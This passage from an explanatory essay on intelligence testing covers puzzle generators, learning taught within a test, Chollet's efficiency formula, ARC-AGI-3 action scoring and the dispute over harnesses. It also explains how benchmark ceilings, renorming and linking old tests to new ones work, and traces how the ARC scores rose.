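| Harder | The original rules, plus each of three shades once per row (4) | 10 |

A program can now generate a family of puzzles from the original version by replacing the circle, square and triangle with any three of ten outlines, in any order, and the dots with any of five kinds of mark. This gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 5 = 3,600 puzzles with the same rules. Embretson wrote 30 puzzle structures like this one, with five versions of each, and gave the puzzles to young adults. The rules, together with features of the drawing such as overlapping shapes, explained more than half of the variation in difficulty.

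An examiner who can predict a puzzle's difficulty can give each person a new one without first trying it out on hundreds of other people, so there is no pool of puzzles to steal. The predictions also support the claim that the test measures reasoning, because the puzzles become harder for the reason the theory gives. But the predictions hold only for people with similar preparation. Someone who has learned to look for three values that each appear once per row will find that rule easy in all 3,600 puzzles.

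### When anyone can run the generator

AI researchers usually publish their generators so that others can check and reuse them. A developer can then use the same generator to make training material, and if it also checks answers, the developer has everything needed to train a model on look-alike puzzles. In 2024 Michael Hodel published programs that produce new examples for each of the 400 public training tasks in the first version of ARC. Reasoning Gym, a collection from 2025, offers more than 100 generators with automatic checkers, and its makers intended it for training as well as testing.

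A much earlier experiment shows why the number of puzzles matters less than how they differ. In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind generated more than a million matrices and trained neural networks on most of them. On new puzzles of the same kind, with eight possible answers, their best standard network scored 62.6%. When they trained it on only the lower half of the range of values, such as lighter shades and smaller sizes, and tested it on the upper half, it scored 17.2%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Both tests used unseen puzzles, but only the second showed how poorly the network did outside its training range. Those networks are primitive by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about today's models. Test makers can still use the design by publishing a generator and withholding some of its rules or values.

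The ARC Prize Foundation went further and built every game by hand. Two games fail its similarity check if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The check relies on the assumption that shared code reflects shared ideas. For example, if the same 500-line program solves two games, it is half as long as two separate 500-line solutions, so the pair fails.

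This threshold is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the shortest possible solutions to two games have 400 and 600 lines. A program that solves both games needs at least 600 lines, so it can be at most 40% shorter than the combined 1,000. The pair therefore passes even if every idea in the shorter solution also appears in the longer one. Programmers rarely write the shortest possible solution, so the check may catch more in practice, but a stricter test would measure how much of the shorter solution the longer one contains. The check also can't compare the hidden games with whatever a company has generated for its own training.

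The Foundation does use programs to screen levels by playing each game at random for up to a million moves. It rejects any level, apart from the introductory ones, that random play solves more than once in 10,000 attempts. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the hardest part was often thinking of new games rather than programming them. Its developers usually had three or four in progress at once, and every game then had to pass its trial with human testers. A generator could have quickly produced 135 variations of a single game, but a model that had learned that game would have been ready for all of them.

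## Teaching everyone the material inside the test

Secret, fresh and abstract questions are all meant to keep test takers from learning the material beforehand. Test designers can instead teach everyone something new during the test and score how well they learn it. This reduces the advantage of people who started out knowing more, but may not remove it, because what people already know affects how quickly they learn.

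### Words that nobody knew

The psychologists Joseph Fagan and Cynthia Holland regarded an IQ score as a measure of knowledge. In their view, what people know depends on how well they process information and on how much of it they encounter. Two people who learn equally well will get different scores on a vocabulary test if one of them has met fewer of the words.

Fagan and Holland (2002), in *Equal Opportunity and Racial Differences in IQ*, compared Black and white adults, largely community college students in Ohio. The white participants did better on conventional vocabulary questions, as they do in most American samples. Fagan and Holland then taught everyone the meanings of words they were unlikely to have met, using definitions or sentences that contained the words. The two groups did equally well on the newly taught words.

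Their second paper, *Racial Equality in Intelligence* (2007), extended the work from vocabulary to sayings, similarities and analogies. In an invented example, the examiner teaches that a tarn is a small mountain lake, then asks which word goes with "mountain" as "tarn" goes with "lake". Finding the answer, "hill", takes some reasoning as well as memory. White participants did better on problems that required specific knowledge they were more likely to have, but the groups did equally well when the problems required only newly taught or widely shared information.

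One objection is that students at the same college may be more alike in ability than Black and white Americans in general, so equal learning among them does not establish the same for the wider population. But the same students differed on conventional questions, so attending the same college had not made them alike in everything.

Another objection is that learning a word's meaning may require less reasoning than an ordinary intelligence test does. Arthur Jensen had argued since the 1960s that Black and white children differed less in simple memory than in abstract reasoning, and a critic could count word learning as simple memory. The analogies partly answer this objection because they require reasoning. However, Fagan and Holland also chose problems that both groups were likely to have the knowledge to solve, and choosing questions this way can itself reduce a gap. The experiments are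 good evidence that a vocabulary gap can exaggerate a difference in the ability to learn, but much weaker evidence that no such difference exists in the whole population.

Teaching everyone the same words also does not give everyone the same start. Someone who has to work out a word's meaning from a sentence needs to know the other words in it, and a keen reader will have had more practice at working out meanings this way.

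### Testing, teaching and testing again

Dynamic assessment is a family of methods for measuring how much people improve with help. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic argument for it in the 1930s. He imagined two children who, on their own, could both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. With some help, one reached the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. They would get the same score on an ordinary test, though they would probably benefit very differently from the next year at school. Reuven Feuerstein later developed such methods in Israel, partly for immigrant children whose low scores on ordinary tests he distrusted.

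The usual procedure is to test, teach and test again. In *Assessing Intellectual Potential in Rural Tanzanian School Children*, Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2002) used it with more than 350 children near Bagamoyo. The children sorted objects, solved simple logic problems and played a version of Twenty Questions. After the first test, most of them had a lesson of about 5 to 10 minutes on each kind of task. A control group took both tests without the lessons.

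The taught children improved only modestly more than the control group, as one would expect from such short lessons. In the control group, the first and second scores correlated at about 0.8, so the children stayed in much the same order. In the taught group the correlation was only about 0.3, which means that a few minutes of teaching had changed the children's order considerably.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the tests gave fairly consistent scores for the untaught control group. The scores after teaching also predicted the children's performance on other mental tests better than the first scores did. For many of these children, the first test had apparently measured how well they understood an unfamiliar task. But a very short lesson may favour children who are quick to follow an adult's instructions, which home and school can also teach.

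The obvious score for such a test is the gain, or the second score minus the first, but it is unreliable because luck affects both scores and subtraction does not remove it. Suppose two children both have a true score of 50 before a lesson and 60 after it. On the first test, one is unlucky and scores 45, while the other is lucky and scores 55. If both score 60 on the second test, their gains are 15 and 5, although they learned the same amount. Luck alone therefore tends to give children with low first scores larger gains.

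Psychologists use reliability to describe how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If two tests have equal spreads and the same reliability, r, and the correlation between them is c, the reliability of the gain is

(r − c) ÷ (1 − c)

With a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, so half the variation in gains is noise even though both tests are reliable. With a correlation of 0.3, it gives 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Gains are therefore more dependable when people respond very differently to teaching than when everyone improves by about the same amount. A gain from 40 to 50 may also mean something different from a gain from 85 to 95, since a child who starts at 85 has few questions left to get right.

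Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby reviewed these difficulties in 1970 and advised researchers to avoid gain scores in most cases. Researchers can instead use the second score alone or compare children who had similar first scores. Ann Brown and Joseph Campione avoided the subtraction by giving a child a problem and a fixed series of hints, from vague to almost complete. They counted how many hints the child needed, and fewer hints meant a better score.

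### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Counting the help someone needs comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [V × D ÷ (P + E)]

V is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at the task. D is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the system has to supply beyond what its training examples contain. P is the system's priors, or how much of the solution it had before it began to learn, and E is the relevant new information it received while learning. The full formula also averages over the sequences of examples that a system might learn from.

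In an example with invented numbers, the newcomer and the practised solver of matrix puzzles reach the same skill, so V is 1 for both. D is also the same for both, at 0.6. Priors are 0.2 for the newcomer and 0.6 for the practised solver, and each needs another 0.2 of experience.

Newcomer: 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5

Practised solver: 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

They give the same answers, but the newcomer gets twice the score. The formula puts prior exposure, which an ordinary test score doesn't show, in the denominator. E measures exposure relevant to the task, so reading a million cookery books would add almost nothing to it for a matrix puzzle.

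Nobody has computed this number for a real AI system. Chollet defines D, P and E using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. Researchers could use the shortest known program as an approximation, but then finding a shorter one would change every system's score. They would also have to choose which tasks count and how much weight to give each, which again requires the kind of value judgement that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe.

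For language models, the split between priors and experience depends on where we say learning begins. A model has few priors and enormous experience if we count from before its training, but most of that experience becomes priors if we count from afterward. The sum of the two might be similar either way, but outsiders can't measure either one without the training data. The ARC benchmarks take an easier approach by limiting tasks to Core Knowledge, in the hope that everyone starts with about the same P.

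### Learning a language from one book

A language model can learn new material during a test if the evaluator puts it in the prompt. KOR-Bench does this with short invented rules. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses much longer material. It gives models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the internet.

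They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters each shared with a correct translation. The best models reached 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials reached 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 the whole set of materials at once and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. Only one human learner was tested, so we can't infer from the comparison how people in general would do.

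It is also unclear what the models learned from the book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. Meta's April 2025 figures for its Llama 4 Maverick model are consistent with this. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. A model that copies patterns from translated sentences has still learned something during the test, but less than the benchmark's title suggests.

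The grammar book has been free to download since 2022, so newer models may have read it in training, and the prompt may partly repeat what they already know. One remedy is to write new material. *CL-bench*, by Shihan Dou and colleagues (2026), includes invented material, such as the laws of a fictional country, and requires models to apply what they have just read. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the text, so prior knowledge alone was almost no help. With the text it solved 23.7%, the highest score of the ten models in the study. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the scores will become outdated sooner than the method of comparing results with and without the text.

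### Counting moves in an unfamiliar game

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find the material as well as learn it. In each game, the player can use up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and has to discover what they do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a lesson. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

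level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the model needs 20, the model's level score is (10 ÷ 20)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the ARC Prize Foundation considered too generous to a model that uses twice as many actions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation saves money by stopping a model that has used five times as many actions as people, so the lowest score for a completed level is (10 ÷ 50)² = 4%. The formula would give 1% to a model that needed 100 actions, but the Foundation would stop that model at 50.

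The human figure comes from the people who finished the level. The Foundation ranks them by number of actions and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two. It originally used the second-best person's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could then set a standard that good players could not reach.

This figure excludes people who gave up, so it describes a successful player rather than an average one. On one public game, only 2 of 14 people finished every level, so the standard for its last level comes from those two. OpenAI has estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. When the Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

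Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that finishes only the first four levels can get at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses. One that finishes only the first gets at most 6.7%. The final score is the average of the scores for all games.

A model that beats people on a level can score more than 100% on it, up to a limit. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives this limit as 115%, as does ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. However, the formula in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 1.15² = 1.3225, or about 132%.

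The difference can matter, for example, when a model finishes all five levels, gets the maximum score on the first four, and needs twice as many actions as people do on the last.

Maximum of 1.15: (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 0.85

Maximum of 1.3225: (10 × 1.3225 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 0.965

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the maximum was 100% until April 2026. A player who beat the standard on nearly every level could therefore still lose marks for one weak level. Extra credit from other levels can now make up for those lost marks. The Foundation's account of its human testing says that a score of 100% means the model matched people on every level, but this is no longer quite true. A model that gets the maximum on four levels out of five can use about 20% more actions than people on the last and still get 100% for the game.

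Like Chollet's formula, counting actions penalizes experience, but it penalizes only experience gained during the game. The count leaves out earlier practice, even on a million similar games, and anything that does not change the game, such as reasoning or running a calculation. A model that explores little because it has seen many such games therefore gets the same score as one that explores little because it draws good conclusions.

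*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) raises a related objection. Two systems may both fail at first and then succeed, one because it worked out what was wrong with its idea and the other because it kept trying new ones. Kim and Kim propose changing the evidence partway through and checking whether the right part of the system's plan changes with it. In a game, for example, a tile that rotated pieces could start changing their colour. A player who had understood the tile should soon drop that one belief and keep the others. Kim and Kim offer this as a design for future tests rather than a result.

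### The dispute over the harness

At the launch in March 2026, the Foundation gave every model the same short instruction, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It provided no tools or advice. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The Foundation kept the harness this simple because it had concluded that a harness built by hand contains its makers' knowledge of particular games and helps little on others. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build more elaborate harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and had then tried these on the rest. One from Duke University let the model write small programs to search the record of its own moves. This was the harness that lifted Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

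That conclusion rests on a few striking cases, and the two games were not equally hard. Half of the 12 people who tried the first game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the second. The harness may have failed on the second game because it was difficult, not because the harness's makers were unfamiliar with it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) argues that the simple harness was causing the low scores. It reports that after every action, the harness threw away the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only the model's moves and short notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. Each view of a game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 views.

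OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises the history when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder quotes him as calling general-purpose settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. Comparisons between companies would be somewhat worse, but he thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

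However, OpenAI's 38.3% is not directly comparable to the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's score came from public games with its own settings, while Claude's came from the Foundation's ranking, which uses hidden games. The Foundation's documents are also inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder.

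The Foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own method for keeping reasoning and summarising earlier steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports both results for the same model on the same hidden games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
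|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning switched off. This is probably because a model without access to its earlier thoughts has to work the game out again before each move, so it needs more effort to play equally well. The Provider Adapter scored higher and also cost less. At maximum effort, the run cost about $26,100 with the Standard harness and $17,300 with the Provider Adapter.

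Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

Scores for later models are harder to compare because ARC Prize's *Results* gives a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each one, such as 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, without naming the harness. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches its Provider Adapter result, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with a provider adapter. The list does not show that the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

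### A harness that writes down the rules

A more ambitious harness, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such software may also help with games its makers haven't studied. Schema has a model write the rules of a game as a program, then checks the program against everything that has happened so far and points out any wrong predictions. The model can search for a winning sequence of moves inside the program without using up actions in the real game. When it plays that sequence in the real game, Schema stops it as soon as the result differs from what the program predicted.

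Zeng and colleagues tested four setups on the 25 public games. With the Foundation's basic harness, scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2%. They also tried the companies' ordinary coding tools, which let a model keep notes and run programs.

| Model | Coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
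| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |

The harness changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Sol at maximum effort beat Fable 5 with the coding tools but lost with Schema, so even a ranking holds only for the harness used to produce it.

Zeng and colleagues tested the system's parts by removing them one at a time on the ten hardest games, using Opus 4.8. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in ordinary prose instead of a program, and to 52.4% when plans kept running after a wrong prediction. On one level, the model needed 65 actions with the planning tool and 233 without it. Its program had predicted everything correctly up to that point, so the extra actions came from poor planning rather than from wrong rules.

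The scoring rule strongly rewards this kind of planning, because each real move lowers the score but searching through thousands of imaginary moves does not. People also think before they move, but few can try that many possibilities without a computer.

Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a benchmark of text games with hidden rules. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, it raised the number of public games won from 11 to 19 out of 21. A harness containing only tricks for ARC-AGI-3 would not produce that gain. But for both benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues used public games, which they could study while designing Schema, so hidden games would better test how well the method generalizes.

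### Which aids a test taker may have

People who design tests for humans have long had to make similar decisions. Army Beta replaced spoken instructions with mime. The Ghanaian teenagers who did fairly well on Raven's matrices had plenty of time to get used to the test first. Schools argue over whether to allow calculators in mathematics exams, and whether someone may read the questions aloud to a pupil with dyslexia. An aid is fair if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Reading the questions aloud is reasonable in a mathematics exam but would defeat the purpose of a reading exam.

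Specialists in testing pupils with disabilities check this by also giving the aid to pupils without disabilities. If the aid removes an irrelevant obstacle, it should help those who face it and do little for everyone else. Stephen Sireci and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2005 and found that extra time helped most pupils, but helped those with disabilities more. Time pressure had evidently been lowering other pupils' scores too.

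The same argument supports letting a model keep its reasoning between moves. People in the Foundation's test centre remembered their plans from one move to the next and did not have to start again from a few notes. The Foundation aims to give people and models the same procedure, but the same procedure can be harder for one of them, just as small print is harder for a short-sighted pupil. A model that keeps its own reasoning gets no information about the game that it has not found out for itself.

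A planning program is harder to classify. It would also help people, perhaps a great deal, so by the specialists' check it does more than remove an obstacle that only models face. As in the dispute over letter strings, whether to allow it depends on what the tester wants to know. A researcher who wants to compare a model's learning with a person's should either withhold the program or give the person one too, and no published ARC-AGI-3 trial has given people one.

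Advice about the games is the easiest case. When Loesche and colleagues told people the rules of Raven's advanced test, the puzzles stopped measuring whether people could discover those rules. A harness that tells a model to look for keys, or which kind of move usually wins, has the same effect. Testers can guard against this by finalizing the harness before its makers have seen the games used for scoring.

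## What happens when scores reach the top of the scale

A test stops measuring its best takers once they get nearly everything right, because greater ability can no longer raise their scores. Psychologists call this a ceiling. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too close to the top for it to separate them. This can happen because ability has grown, exposure to the test has grown, or the items were too easy from the start. Each cause needs a different remedy, but all three can produce the same scores.

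### Three ways to score 95%

Item response theory, a family of statistical models behind many large testing programmes, shows why. In its simplest form, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

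Prior exposure to a test works like extra ability that applies only to that test. In an invented example, three models take tests whose items are all equally difficult.

| Model | Ability | Help from exposure | Difficulty of the items | Ability + help − difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a strong reasoner | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| B, which has practised | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
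| C, on an easy test | 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 95% |

The score depends only on the total, which is 3 for each model, so more questions of the same kind would not separate them. An unfamiliar test with a difficulty of 1 would separate A from B and C, because A would still score 95% while the other two would drop to 50%. A tester can check whether a test was too easy by giving it to a model of modest ability that has had no practice, though unpracticed models are hard to find. With an ability of 1, that model would score 50% on B's test and 95% on C's.

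A ceiling also hides differences in ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On questions with a difficulty of 0, they score 95% and 98%, a gap that chance could easily hide on a 100-question test. On questions with a difficulty of 3.5, they score 38% and 62%.

### Resetting the average

The usual remedy in intelligence testing is renorming, in which the publisher gives the test to a new reference group and resets the average to 100. On most modern tests the conversion is roughly

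IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group average) ÷ group spread

Suppose a test has 60 puzzles, and the first reference group solves 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone who solves 48 gets an IQ of 115. A generation later, a new reference group averages 52 with a standard deviation of 5, and someone who solves 48 gets an IQ of 88.

Renorming a test can change people's diagnoses even when their reasoning has stayed the same. In 2003 Tomoe Kanaya and colleagues published a study of American pupils near the cut-off for what schools then called mental retardation. Pupils lost an average of 5.6 points when schools retested them with a newly normed edition, and they were more likely to get the diagnosis than pupils who retook the old one.

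New norms keep scores comparable among people of the same generation, but they don't explain why the average rose, and they don't make the test any harder. In the example, a perfect 60 corresponded to an IQ of about 138 under the first norms and 124 under the second, so the test can no longer separate people above 124. Rankings of AI models have the same limitations. The best model ranks first no matter how much the whole field has improved, and a ranking cannot separate models that all score 99%.

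### Adding harder items

Raising the ceiling requires harder items. Raven's standard test had 60 puzzles, and by the 1990s many able teenagers and young adults were solving nearly all of them. In 1998 the publishers released a revised version, the Standard Progressive Matrices Plus, which kept the same number and kind of puzzles but included harder ones so that the test could again separate people at the top.

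Adding harder puzzles works if they are harder because they require more reasoning. A matrix that combines more rules does, but one whose lines are too faint to see lowers scores without testing reasoning. If scores had risen because people had learned how matrices work, harder matrices would still reward that knowledge. The revision restored the test's ability to distinguish between people, but neither it nor the causes of the Flynn effect settle whether later generations reason better.

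### Linking an old test to a new one

A test maker who replaces items still needs to know what a score on the new form would have been on the old one. Test makers usually solve this by keeping some items in both forms. In an invented example, one group takes the old form, another takes the new form ten years later, and both forms contain items P, Q and R. The statistician analyses the groups separately and sets each group's average ability to zero.

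| Shared item | Difficulty for the first group | Difficulty for the second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The items have not changed, so if they seem half a unit easier, the second group must be half a unit more able on average. The statistician therefore adds 0.5 to every ability and difficulty from the new form. A new item's difficulty of 1.5 becomes 2.0 on the old scale, and the statistician can now compare people who took different forms.

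The calculation depends on the shared items being equally familiar to both groups. Suppose item R has leaked, making it a further 0.9 units easier for the second group. Its difference becomes 1.4, and the average of the three rises to 0.8, so the second group seems to have gained 0.3 more than it did. The statistician can see that R is out of line and drop it. But if all three items have become 0.9 units easier, all the differences are 1.4 and none stands out. The estimated gain is then 1.4 units, of which only 0.5 is ability. DIF analysis has the same limitation, because an advantage that all items share looks like ability.

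Even well-kept items can fail to link scores from different tests if the testing conditions change. In 1986 NAEP, the American national assessment, seemed to show that reading ability among 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen sharply in two years. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick traced much of the drop to changes in the test booklets, including the order and timing of the items. Beaton advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Changing the evaluation harness can distort a comparison between AI models in the same way.

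AI testers can link an old benchmark to a new one by giving the new one to a model that took the old one, because a stored copy of a language model doesn't change. Psychologists can't do this with people, since a person tested in 2016 has learned things by 2026. The old model also cannot have learned the new items, because it finished training before anyone wrote them. This method works only if the old model can solve some of the new items and its developer still makes it available.

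### How three versions of ARC filled up

ARC-AGI has needed replacing twice since 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation is working on a fourth version. The table shows how the best scores on hidden tasks rose, and whether each came from a system built for the benchmark or from a general model. The general models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 were measured with the Foundation's own basic harness.

| Date | Version | System | Type | Score |
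|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner | Built for the task | About 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best open-source competition entry | Built for the task | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3 | General model | 87.5% |
| February 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | General model | 96% |
| November 2025 | 2 | NVARC, competition winner | Built for the task | 24.03% |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | General model | 84.6% |
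| December 2026 | 2 | Fields Model, competition winner | Built for the task | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | General model | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | General model | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | 3 | Tufa Labs, competition winner | Built for the task | 72.56% |

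The early competition scores come from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the February 2026 scores from the survey by Vahdati and colleagues. The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figure from ARC Prize, and the results of 4 December 2026 from Faisal. Those results also include a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the basic harness, compared with the 100% it reached with its provider's own method for keeping its reasoning.

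Competition entries and commercial models work under very different conditions. An ARC-AGI-2 competition entry must run offline on four graphics processors and finish within 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized open model can write about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per task in that time. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the budget for these entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, while Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 per task. Four competition teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026, so a high score no longer requires an expensive commercial model.

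"General model" is also a loose label. The training data for the o3 version that scored 87.5% included public ARC tasks. Other teams put a general model inside software written for ARC. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) lists such results between 85% and 95% on ARC-AGI-2 by mid-2026, but they come from the public tasks, which the models may have seen in training.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, The Decoder called the first two versions "effectively saturated". This was premature for ARC-AGI-2, on which the best general model had scored 84.6% and the best competition entry 24%, but it was fair by December. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average test taker solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The winning program therefore does considerably better than a typical person, though the people and the program did not work on exactly the same tasks.

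### Why the ARC scores rose

All three causes of a full scale probably contributed, in different proportions for each version.

Some of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were too easy in a way its designers had not foreseen. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most of them needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and programs could solve some by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. The 2020 winner used this method. ARC-AGI-2 required longer chains of reasoning, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. Gemini 3 Deep Think still scored nearly 85% on it within a year, so making the tasks harder delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

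Exposure probably helped on both grid versions, because developers could train models on look-alike tasks, but ability grew too. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that getting existing systems to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, and the competition results supported this within the year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, whereas the 2025 winner's had 4 billion. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step checks and revises their answers. One of the final versions in each competition used a model that had been trained further by trial and error.

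Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than one. That is plausible, and it means the jump from 24% to 91% combines the effects of a stronger general model, better use of the computing budget and relevant practice. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these effects. A useful one would run the 2026 software with the best open model of 2025, and the 2025 software with the best open model of 2026. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small cannot have absorbed much of the internet, so a score that would have won in 2025 does not require broad knowledge. However, the model could still have been trained on many similar puzzles.

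The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of growing ability, because the hidden games mostly differ in kind from the public ones. The rise is steep partly because the scoring rule squares a model's efficiency. If a model goes from using four times as many actions as people to twice as many, its efficiency doubles but its score on a level quadruples, from 6.25% to 25%. The rule also caps scores at human performance. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so ARC-AGI-3 can hardly measure further improvement with the provider's own harness.

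The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Raven's publishers, by contrast, added harder puzzles of the same kind in 1998. ARC-AGI-3 replaced grids with games, and ARC-AGI-4 will again change what the test measures. A low score on it would show that models lack something, but not that scores on the older versions had overstated models' ability to find rules.

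Chollet has a consistent reason for replacing saturated benchmarks. In December 2024 he wrote that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, a saturated benchmark has served its purpose, and what matters is whether anyone can still make another. But scores start low again with each new version, which can make steady progress look like a return to the beginning.

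### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Models that have taken two benchmarks can link them, even if the benchmarks share no items. Turning Rasch's formula round gives

θ − b = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which puts it 2.59 units above the difficulty of the first and 0.79 above that of the second. If each benchmark behaved like a single item, ARC-AGI-2 would be 1.8 units harder. The survey by Vahdati and colleagues gives enough scores to repeat the calculation for two other models.

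| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Extra difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | 1.5 |

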